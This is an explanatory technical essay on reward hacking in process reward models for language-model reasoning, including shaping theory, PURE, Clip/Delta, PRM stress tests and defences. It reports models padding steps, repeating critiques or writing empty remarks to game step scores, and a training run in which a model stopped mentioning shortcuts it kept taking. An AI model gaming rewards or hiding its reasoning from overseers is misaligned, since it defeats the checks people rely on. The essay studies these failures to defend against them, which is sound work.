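A language model can repeat itself within a single answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two responses to a question, write critiques of them and choose the better one. The model earned a reward for the right choice and an additional one if its critiques were similar enough to a person's, with the cut-off set at a similarity of 0.5.

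The researchers first measured similarity by recall, the share of the person's points that the model's critiques covered. An extra critique cannot lower recall, so the model learned to write far too many. Its training reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

They then switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for precision, the share of the model's critiques that match a human point. In long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, the reward for critiques rose, and the reward for right choices fell.

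Repetition can get critiques past the cut-off. Suppose a person makes two points, and the model writes one critique that matches a point and three that match neither. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33, so the critiques earn nothing. If the model writes the matching critique nine times, keeps the other three, and each copy counts, precision rises to 9/12 = 0.75 and F1 to 0.6. The critiques now earn the reward although they contain nothing new. The researchers used a language model to measure similarity, and they responded by telling it to check for repeated arguments first.

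### Why changes in a potential cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Moving from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

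Suppose that γ = 1 and an attempt passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. The extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A loop ends in the state where it began, so its extra rewards add up to zero. Riding the bicycle 10 metres closer to the goal would add 10 to the reward, riding it 10 metres farther away would subtract 10, and riding a full circle would add nothing.

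If the potential is 0 at the end of every attempt, the total extra reward is −Φ(s_0), whatever the learner does along the way. With a discount factor below 1, the discounted sum also reduces to −Φ(s_0). The same cancellation applies from any later state s, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the expected return with the extra rewards. Every action in state s loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best.

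Extra rewards of any other form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows enough about the task to rule this out. For example, if the extra rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, looping can beat reaching the goal in some tasks. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards of this kind and showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals.

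*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975. The notes add that if the potential equals the value function, the modified problem's value function is zero everywhere. When the potential is the best policy's value function, the best action earns 0 on average and any worse action earns less, so a learner could choose well by looking only at the next reward. Designers rarely have such a potential, because finding it amounts to solving the task.

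### How a cut-off brings the loops back

When a language model writes a solution, the progress rewards that Setlur and colleagues proposed have the safe form, because each reward is the change in a potential, here the prover's chance of success. Once a cut-off turns these rewards into labels, the model can again gain reward by going in loops.

Suppose the chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in three steps and then falls back to 0.6. With a cut-off of 0, the steps earn these rewards:

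| Chance of success | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 0.7 | +0.1 | +1 |
| 0.7 → 0.8 | +0.1 | +1 |
| 0.8 → 0.9 | +0.1 | +1 |
| 0.9 → 0.6 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Total for the lap | 0 | +2 |

The one large fall in each lap subtracts only as much as a small rise adds, so ten laps earn the learner +20 even though it ends where it started.

A language model can't return to an earlier state, because its text only gets longer, but its chance of success can rise and fall repeatedly. A model could make a mistake, repair it in three small steps and then repeat the cycle. All four labels in each cycle would be correct, because the mistake lowers the chance of success and each repair step raises it.

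Raising the cut-off to 0.2 gives every step of this lap a bad label. But a lap with two rises of 0.3 and one fall of 0.6 would still earn +1 in total. For any cut-off below 0.5, the chance of success can rise twice by more than the cut-off before a single fall cancels both rises. A cut-off of 0.5 or more prevents this, because two such rises in a row would take the chance of success above 1. However, very few honest steps raise the chance of success by 0.5, so nearly every step would earn −1 and training would favour stopping early.

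Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the size of each change when they use it as a reward. If they need two-valued labels, they can use them in methods that don't add them up, such as advantage conditioning.

### Capping and differencing step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM on labels from the one-success rule, with eight continuations per step. They then added its score for every step to the reward for a right answer. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so even a poor step added something to the total. They saw severe padding in a reasoning model trained this way and tested two fixes.

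A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to exploit this. Given the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 and asked for the tenth term, it wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Establish formula", which scored 0.96. Later steps were single words or emoji, and the word "nothing" scored 0.13. The step scores added up to 146.42, while a right answer was worth 5 in the main experiments.

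Simple corrections for length were not reliable. Some correct solutions scored higher after researchers padded them with nonsense steps or repeated sentences, even with a fixed penalty per step or rewards adjusted for length.

Their first repair, which they call Clip, puts a cap on each step's reward:

reward = min(score − η, 0).

If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.4 earns −0.5. Good steps add nothing, so padding can't raise the total. But the cap alone has the same drawback as a strict cut-off, because a model can get the highest possible total, 0, by writing nothing. The reward for a right answer has to provide the incentive to continue.

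The other repair, Delta, gives each step its score minus the next step's score, except that the final step earns 0 and the step before it keeps its full score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, they earn 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The total is 0.9, the score of the first step, and adding more steps would not change it. For any step before the last, its reward and all later step rewards add up to that step's score. The weak third step therefore gets a credit of 0.3, plus any reward for the answer, and later steps cannot raise the 0.3.

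Delta subtracts the next score from the current one, which is the reverse of a potential-based reward, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply to it. A high-scoring step still has an advantage over a low-scoring one, but the advantage is at most 1, and a right answer is worth 5. At any one step, the model therefore gains from a higher-scoring choice only if that choice lowers the chance of a right answer by less than 20 percentage points.

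The table shows accuracy on MATH for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. All the trained versions also received the reward for right answers.

| Extra reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| None | 30.6% |
| Sum of step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Standardised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

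Capping the step scores (Clip) and differencing them (Delta) both prevented the collapse, but the best result was less than 1 point above training on right answers alone. A difference that small could come from chance in a single training run. But combining Clip and Delta also helped on five other Qwen models, with one exception among the measures the researchers used.

Designers can also give step rewards only when the final result is right. Liu and colleagues describe a code-generation method in which the step reward depends on whether the program works. Wang and colleagues used a similar rule for their critique model, which got the reward for critiques only if it chose the better response. The model averaged 63.4% on seven test sets with the rule and 62.8% without it. Requiring a correct result removes the reward for 100 steps of padding with no answer. But a correct solution with 30 good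 steps still gets more reward than one with ten, so a model can pad the solutions it gets right.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, introduced PURE, a method that trains the model to raise a solution's lowest step score rather than the sum of its step scores. They noted that researchers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rate each one by its lowest step score, while reinforcement learning adds the scores up. In a blog post about the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they didn't multiply the scores because a product can't handle negative scores and shrinks toward zero in long solutions.

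Under PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and any later steps get 0. If a model writes three sensible planning steps and then three faulty lines of working, the planning steps get the score of the worst faulty line.

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, first step | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Plan, second step | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
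| Plan, third step | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Working, first line | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Working, second line | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Working, third line | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

When training sums the step scores, it makes the start of the plan more likely and the steps that work out the answer less likely. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem. If training uses the lowest step score instead, good planning can't make up for a mistake, and padding doesn't help because an extra step can't raise the lowest score.

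In practice, the method multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and then adds up the results as usual. Existing training software can therefore use it with only a change to the rewards. In the example, the worst step gets about 94% of the weight.

The researchers trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. When they summed the step scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average accuracy on five test sets had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Including checked answers did not prevent the collapse. When they used the lowest step score instead of the sum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates.

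| Reward (PURE's minimum for step scores) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 38.6% | 33.5% |
| Checked answers only | 48.3% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only | 49.3% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, with checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as checked answers alone, and the mixture did best on all three models. The mixture's 53.3% average depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and both alternatives scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, the mixture averaged 46.0%, step scores 45.4% and checked answers 45.3%. The reported results also come from the best version of each model saved during training, which tends to make them look better than they would on new problems.

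Training with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH500 as training with checked answers, in about 30% as many updates. This count leaves out the computation for running the PRM and the work of collecting its human labels.

### Failures that remained under PURE

Every model that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone eventually gamed them. In one run, the share of right answers fell sharply after about 270 updates, while the total score from the process reward model (PRM) rose. The researchers tracked the share of right answers but didn't use it in training, so it was an independent measure of the goal.

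The model had learned to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a remark cannot reflect the fact that no solution follows. Taking the minimum step score also favours short responses, because they have fewer chances of a low score. If each step of a genuine solution has a 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution gets no low scores only 35% of the time. Using checked answers for a tenth of the problems counteracted this, since a polite remark never earns the reward for a right answer.

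In another failure, the model put its whole solution into one step. The cause was the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. An early version subtracted the other answers' average reward per step from each step's reward. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total reward of 0.5. The five-step answer ends up with 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 0, and the one-step answer with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Training therefore favoured fewer steps until a single score covered the entire solution. The researchers fixed this by calculating the baseline per token, so dividing the same text into fewer steps no longer helped.

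Checking the final answers did not prevent every collapse. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training broke down at update 365. Four updates earlier, the model had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions with correct answers. The answer checker accepted them, and training quickly made the repetition more common. Using a repetition detector to give these solutions a reward of 0 helped little, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. The PRM could have given the repeated steps low scores, but its training data contained no examples of such repetition.

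## How learners exploit mistakes in the labelling model

The repetition that ended one of PURE's training runs was unfamiliar material for the PRM that scored it. Every labelling model, whether a PRM or a language-model judge, can mislabel unfamiliar steps. Researchers measure its accuracy on steps that ordinary language models write, but training changes what the learner writes. Steps that wrongly get good labels become more common, so a type of mistake too rare to affect the accuracy score can eventually make most of the labels wrong.

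### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a learner writes three kinds of step.

| Kind of step | Share at the start | Chance of a good label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 90% |
| Plainly bad | 39% | 5% |
| Empty but fluent | 1% | 99% |

An empty step might be "we now carefully apply the relevant principles". At the start, the labels are right for 91% of steps. Nearly every empty step gets the wrong label, but a test of 1,000 steps would contain only about ten of them, so leaving them out would raise the measured accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

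Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of step by that kind's chance of a good label, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A learner would follow this rule if it wrote many steps, discarded those labelled bad and copied the rest exactly. In the first round, the products are 0.54, 0.0195 and 0.0099, which add up to 0.5694. The share of sound steps therefore rises from 60% to 0.54/0.5694, or about 95%.

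| Round | Sound | Bad | Empty | Positive share | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 57% | 91% |
| 1 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 87% | 89% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.2% | 2% | 90% | 88% |
| 20 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 91% | 81% |
| 43 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 95% | 45% |
| 80 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 99% | 4% |

At first, the bad steps disappear, as the designer wants, and sound steps peak near 98% after two or three rounds. Empty steps then gain on sound ones by a factor of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 each round, because an empty step has a 99% chance of a good label and a sound step has a 90% chance. Empty steps start at a sixtieth of the number of sound steps, and 1.1^43 is about 60, so they are as common as sound steps by round 43. The labelling model is the same in round 80 as at the start, but it is now nearly always wrong because almost all steps are empty and it labels 99% of empty steps good.

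The positive share gives no warning, because it rises in every round. If f is a step's chance of a good label, the average of f in the next round is

E[f²] / E[f] = E[f] + Var(f) / E[f].

A variance can't be negative, so the average can't fall. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same result for natural selection, where f is an organism's fitness, and notes that it is guaranteed only if mutations are very rare. If a learner keeps trying new kinds of step, its positive share could likewise dip from time to time.

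*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some reinforcement learning methods follow equations of this form, with an action's value in place of fitness. But real training adjusts a network, so one update affects many similar steps at once, and the table's round numbers are not a forecast. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common in real runs.

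If only 0.01% of the steps were empty at the start, instead of 1%, they would still become as common as sound steps by about round 91, so a hundredfold reduction only roughly doubles the delay. The outcome depends mainly on whether the learner can find any kind of step that gets good labels more often than sound steps do.

Searching harder for highly rated steps can do similar damage without any training. In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote several candidates for each next step and continued from the one that a PRM scored highest. Using a PRM trained on PRM800K, the model solved 70.0% of the test problems with two candidates per step but only 57.7% with 24.

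They then trained a second PRM on pairs of consecutive steps as well as single ones, so it could credit a mistake followed by a repair. With this PRM, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 80.0%. All these figures are close to multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had about 90 problems and that the first PRM's decline amounts to 11 of them. The decline also didn't appear when the researchers trained the ordinary PRM on Monte Carlo labels. In that experiment, a 72-billion-parameter model improved from 23.3% with two candidates to 70.0% with 512.

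### What a different cut-off changes

A stricter cut-off makes every kind of step less likely to get a good label, but some kinds are affected more than others. Suppose empty steps score higher than most sound ones. The table shows plausible rates of good labels at three cut-offs, with the same starting shares as before.

| Cut-off | Sound labelled good | Bad labelled good | Empty labelled good | Peak share of sound steps | Sound steps fall below half |
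|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 98% | 30% | 99.9% | 98%, round 7 | round 214 |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 99% | 98%, round 2 | round 43 |
| Stricter | 70% | 1% | 97% | 97%, round 2 | round 13 |

The stricter cut-off removes bad steps faster, but it also rejects many sound ones, which gives empty steps a larger advantage. With the looser cut-off, the learner takes a few more rounds to improve but then stays near its best for much longer.

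The effect reverses if empty steps get middling scores. Suppose they all score about 0.6, while most sound steps score above 0.8. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 then changes the label on nearly every empty step from good to bad, while most sound steps stay good. A designer therefore can't tell which way to move the cut-off without checking the scores of some steps that fool the labelling model.

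### Two PRMs that rewarded opposite habits

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested whether ordinary training produces such steps. They studied Skywork's PRMs and the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained with consensus filtering. Skywork's PRMs predict the chance of success, so the researchers rated each solution by the score of its last step. The other PRM detects errors, so they used its lowest step score.

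They first edited solutions from ProcessBench and measured how the edits changed the scores from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which range from 0 to 1. Some edits altered only the style and should not have affected the scores, while others broke the link between the solution and the question or added a false assumption.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
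| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style did not affect either PRM's scores, which is the correct behaviour. But unfounded assumptions hardly changed the scores from Skywork's PRM, and Qwen's gave nearly the same score with or without the question. The paper's main text describes Skywork's PRM as much better at detecting a mismatched question, but the averages in the appendix show a larger fall in Qwen's scores, so it is unclear which is better at this. The researchers also ran an automated search for misleading text, which worked on a smaller Skywork PRM but not on Qwen's.

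The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a demanding American school maths competition, using PRM scores as the only reward. They tracked the share of right answers separately.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one right answer on the competition's 30 problems. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which fits the Qwen run better than the Skywork run.

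The model learned opposite behaviours from the two PRMs. With Skywork's, it wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning, while with Qwen's it answered every problem with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that detects mistakes has no basis for marking it down. PURE's models exploited the same weakness with their polite remarks.

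To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rewording, so rewording removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). In the first test, rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average, so the weakness became important only once training rewarded the model for exploiting it.

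The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning. The model may have produced mathematical content that the PRM scored highly but that didn't lead to a right answer.

These experiments were a severe test. The learner was small and the problems were very hard for it, so it produced few right solutions for training to reinforce. It also practised on a small set of problems and received no outcome reward. A stronger model on easier problems might have improved for longer, or avoided the collapse if correct final answers had also been rewarded. The results show that neither PRM was safe as the only reward for this learner. But Qwen's PRM strongly penalised changed numbers, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning.

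### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

The developers of a leading reasoning model had already decided against PRMs. The first version of DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises it, gave three reasons:

- Designers can't easily say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- They can't easily judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
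- A model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining.

The revised version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), applies the last objection to all neural reward models for reasoning tasks, even those that score only final answers. DeepSeek instead used programs that compared answers with known solutions, ran code against tests and checked the format. With these rewards alone, its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 over 10,400 updates. This shows that a model can learn to reason well without step labels, at least where a program can check the answers, but not what would have happened with both kinds of reward.

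The company did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which no simple program can check. In a final stage of 1,700 updates, it used these preference rewards only for the last 400, because the researchers had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

Later work has answered some of the objections, mostly for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes PRMs that score every token, merge neighbouring steps or divide a solution according to the model's confidence. None of these methods defines a step in a legal argument or an essay. Judging steps has also become more reliable. Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering to train PRMs that found errors more accurately than the language model that helped to label their data.

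Retraining also takes less work now. The survey describes PRIME, which updates its PRM during training, using the learner's own attempts and their final results, so nobody has to label new steps.

DeepSeek's claim that learners will inevitably exploit a PRM is harder to assess. Every PURE model trained on step scores alone eventually exploited its PRM, which supports the claim. Adding checked answers for some problems helped, but those runs lasted hundreds of updates, not ten thousand. In the worked example, stopping the test at round 20 would have shown 90% sound steps and missed most of the decline.

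### When labels teach a model to stay silent

A PRM can only judge what the learner writes down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty acted like a bad label on any reasoning that revealed a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

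*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 open. With the 26% increase, those 100 would have become 126, about 46 of them silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by its language alone would have thought it had improved a lot.

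In a comparable run that excluded the model's reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This supports the view that the penalty had caused it to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. DeepSeek took a similar precaution with its helpfulness model, which scored only the final summary, although its safety model also read the reasoning.

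The same problem limits how far step labels can make reasoning more honest. Labelling a line of mathematics "good" rewards the learner for writing a line that looks correct, whether or not the line helped it find the answer.

### Keeping a reward for right answers

The simplest defence is to reward right answers as well as good steps. Suppose a right answer adds w to the reward, and the learner reaches the right answer 60% of the time with sound steps but only 10% of the time with empty steps. Sound steps then earn 0.9 + 0.6w on average and empty steps earn 0.99 + 0.1w, so sound steps earn more if w is above 0.18.

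This works only if the empty steps make right answers less likely. No value of w can stop a learner from adding empty steps to a solution that it would get right anyway.

PURE's results fit both cases: adding some checked answers helped all three models, but one run still collapsed into repetitive, correct solutions.

The answer check can also reward the wrong behaviour, as with the lenient verifier that accepted unboxed answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that guess an answer to a science problem and then check whether it fits, instead of deriving it. It conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because a guess that passes the check gets the same reward as a proper derivation. The suggested remedy is to penalise guessing as well as wrong answers, which would require step labels again. No training experiment has yet tested the conjecture.

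### Paying for good steps only after success

Wang and colleagues used a stricter arrangement for their critique model, giving step rewards only to solutions with right answers. Liu and colleagues describe a method called PAPO that uses step scores only to compare right answers with each other. Another method, PROF, uses step scores to choose training examples. It keeps only right answers whose steps score well and wrong answers whose steps score badly.

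These rules discard the step labels on problems where the learner needs them most. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, PAPO's labels can't distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one. The rules also still allow padding and stylish writing in correct solutions. The small gain that Wang and colleagues measured is weak evidence for the rules.

### Exploring with step labels, then training on results

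Step labels can also guide the search for good attempts without being used to reward the final model. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language-model agents in two tasks, finding and buying suitable products on a simulated shopping website and doing household chores in a text-based simulation.

Each cycle of their method has three stages:

1. They copy the current model and train the copy on step rewards for three updates.
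2. The copy attempts the tasks. The researchers erase the step rewards from its attempts and attach the real outcome rewards instead.
3. They train the original model for three updates on outcome rewards alone. Seven-eighths of the data come from its own attempts and one-eighth from the copy's most successful ones.

The next cycle then starts from the improved model. If the copy has learned to earn step rewards without completing the task, its attempts get low outcome rewards, so the original model has no incentive to imitate them.

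The researchers compared this method with ordinary training across three learning algorithms, two tasks and two model sizes. The method had the higher average success rate in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 12 percentage points. With GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on the shopping task rose from 65.1% to 70.6%.

They also trained that model on step rewards alone. Its success rate rose and then fell while its step reward kept rising. This is direct evidence that the step rewards were misleading and that they could still help when used only for exploration.

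The comparison with ordinary training slightly favours the new method because it does not count the updates to the copies. In a fairer test, which changed only the copies' training from step rewards to outcome rewards, the final model succeeded 64.1% of the time, 6.5 points below the full method. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which varied by more than 4 points, so the step rewards are likely but not certain to help. Filling the one-eighth share with the model's own earlier attempts lowered the success rate further, to 57.0%.

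### Retraining the labelling model

Designers can also correct the labels as the learner changes. In the worked example, empty steps make up 10% of all steps by round 20. If the designer then retrains the PRM so that it labels only 5% of empty steps good, these steps almost vanish within two rounds.

But retraining the labelling model removes only the exploit that the designer has found. If another kind of empty step makes up 0.01% of steps and still gets a good label 99% of the time, the learner will later produce mostly that kind. The labelling model therefore has to be retrained for as long as the learner is training.

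PRIME can retrain the PRM continuously because it learns from final results. Liu and colleagues describe another method, rePIRL, which alternates between updating the PRM and updating the learner. Both methods keep the PRM's training data close to what the learner currently writes, but they also carry over any errors in the results they learn from. If the answer checker accepts repetitive solutions, a PRM trained on its results may learn to label repetitive steps as good. A model trained on the learner's own attempts may also memorise them, which SimPT avoided by scoring each attempt with a value function that had not been trained on it.

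### Stopping before the decline

In the worked example, a designer who stopped training after round two or three would have a nearly perfect learner. The model trained only on step rewards for the shopping task had a similar peak. Stopping at the peak requires a measure of success that isn't used in training, but it doesn't require better labels.

The measure has to be sensitive enough to catch a slow decline. Between rounds 2 and 10, the share of sound steps falls only from 98% to 96%, and a check of 100 steps would probably miss the drop. By round 20 the share is 90%, and the same check would probably detect it. Other failures are much faster. One PURE run broke down four updates after the first repetitive solutions appeared, so a test every 50 updates would have come too late to prevent the breakdown.

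Stopping training early also limits how much the learner can gain. DeepSeek could keep its preference rewards to 400 updates because the model had already learned to reason from rewards based on checked answers. A learner that depends on step labels from the start lacks that earlier training, so it may perform poorly even at its best point.

### What stress tests can and cannot certify

Designers can look for weaknesses before training starts. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) took correct solutions to grade-school problems and edited them to make the answers wrong. An edit counted as an exploit if it raised the PRM's score for the solution. They searched five kinds of edit at five sizes, such as adding a little or a lot of confident "verification", and kept the worst exploit in each of the 25 categories. Searching only for the worst exploit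 overall would tend to return many versions of the same one.

How a designer combines the step scores made a large difference. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, padding produced 44 exploits when the researchers averaged the scores and only one when they used the lowest score. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average of u changes the overall average by

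m(u − r) / (k + m).

When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding four padded steps that average 0.95 to four steps that average 0.7 raises the score by 0.125, from 0.7 to 0.825. When the score is that of the lowest step, extra steps can never raise it, though rewriting the weakest step can. But Tiwari and colleagues' model learned to write one empty sentence under lowest-step scoring, so resistance to padding doesn't make a process reward model safe to train on.

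Shihab and Afrin then trained the PRM on the exploits they had found and repeated the search from new starting points. The exploit rate fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest gain in score fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. These rates correspond to 4 cases in 27 before the training and 1 or 2 in 27 after it, so they rest on very little data. Separate repeats gave clearer results, as exploits fell from 44 to 1 on the original kind of problem and from 41 to 0 on MATH-500. The PRM remained as good as before at choosing among four solutions.

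Shihab and Afrin prove that a large danger can remain after designers have repaired 96% of the categories, because the worst exploit may be in the other 4%. They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 categories whose weaknesses they knew in advance. After a search had covered and repaired 96% of the grid, the worst remaining weakness was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. At 99.8%, with one category left, it was 15% as severe.

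Putting a limit on the worst case also requires assuming that similar edits have similar effects. Suppose every tested edit now gains at most ε, the gain changes by at most L for each unit of distance between edits, and no possible edit is farther than r from a tested one. The worst possible gain is then at most ε + Lr. With ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.2, that limit is 0.12. But a designer would need reliable values for L and r and a way to measure the distance between any two pieces of reasoning, and the 25 categories provide none of these. They also leave out any trick that the designers didn't think of.

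Tiwari and colleagues recommend adding a trial run of reinforcement learning, in which a learner looks for weaknesses by itself. In their own tests, Qwen's PRM gave much lower scores when they changed the numbers in a question or added a false assumption, yet a small model learned to get full marks without any mathematics in fewer than 100 updates. But a trial run covers only the learner and the length of training that the designer tries. An exploit that starts at 0.01% of steps, as in the worked example, would still be almost invisible after 20 rounds.
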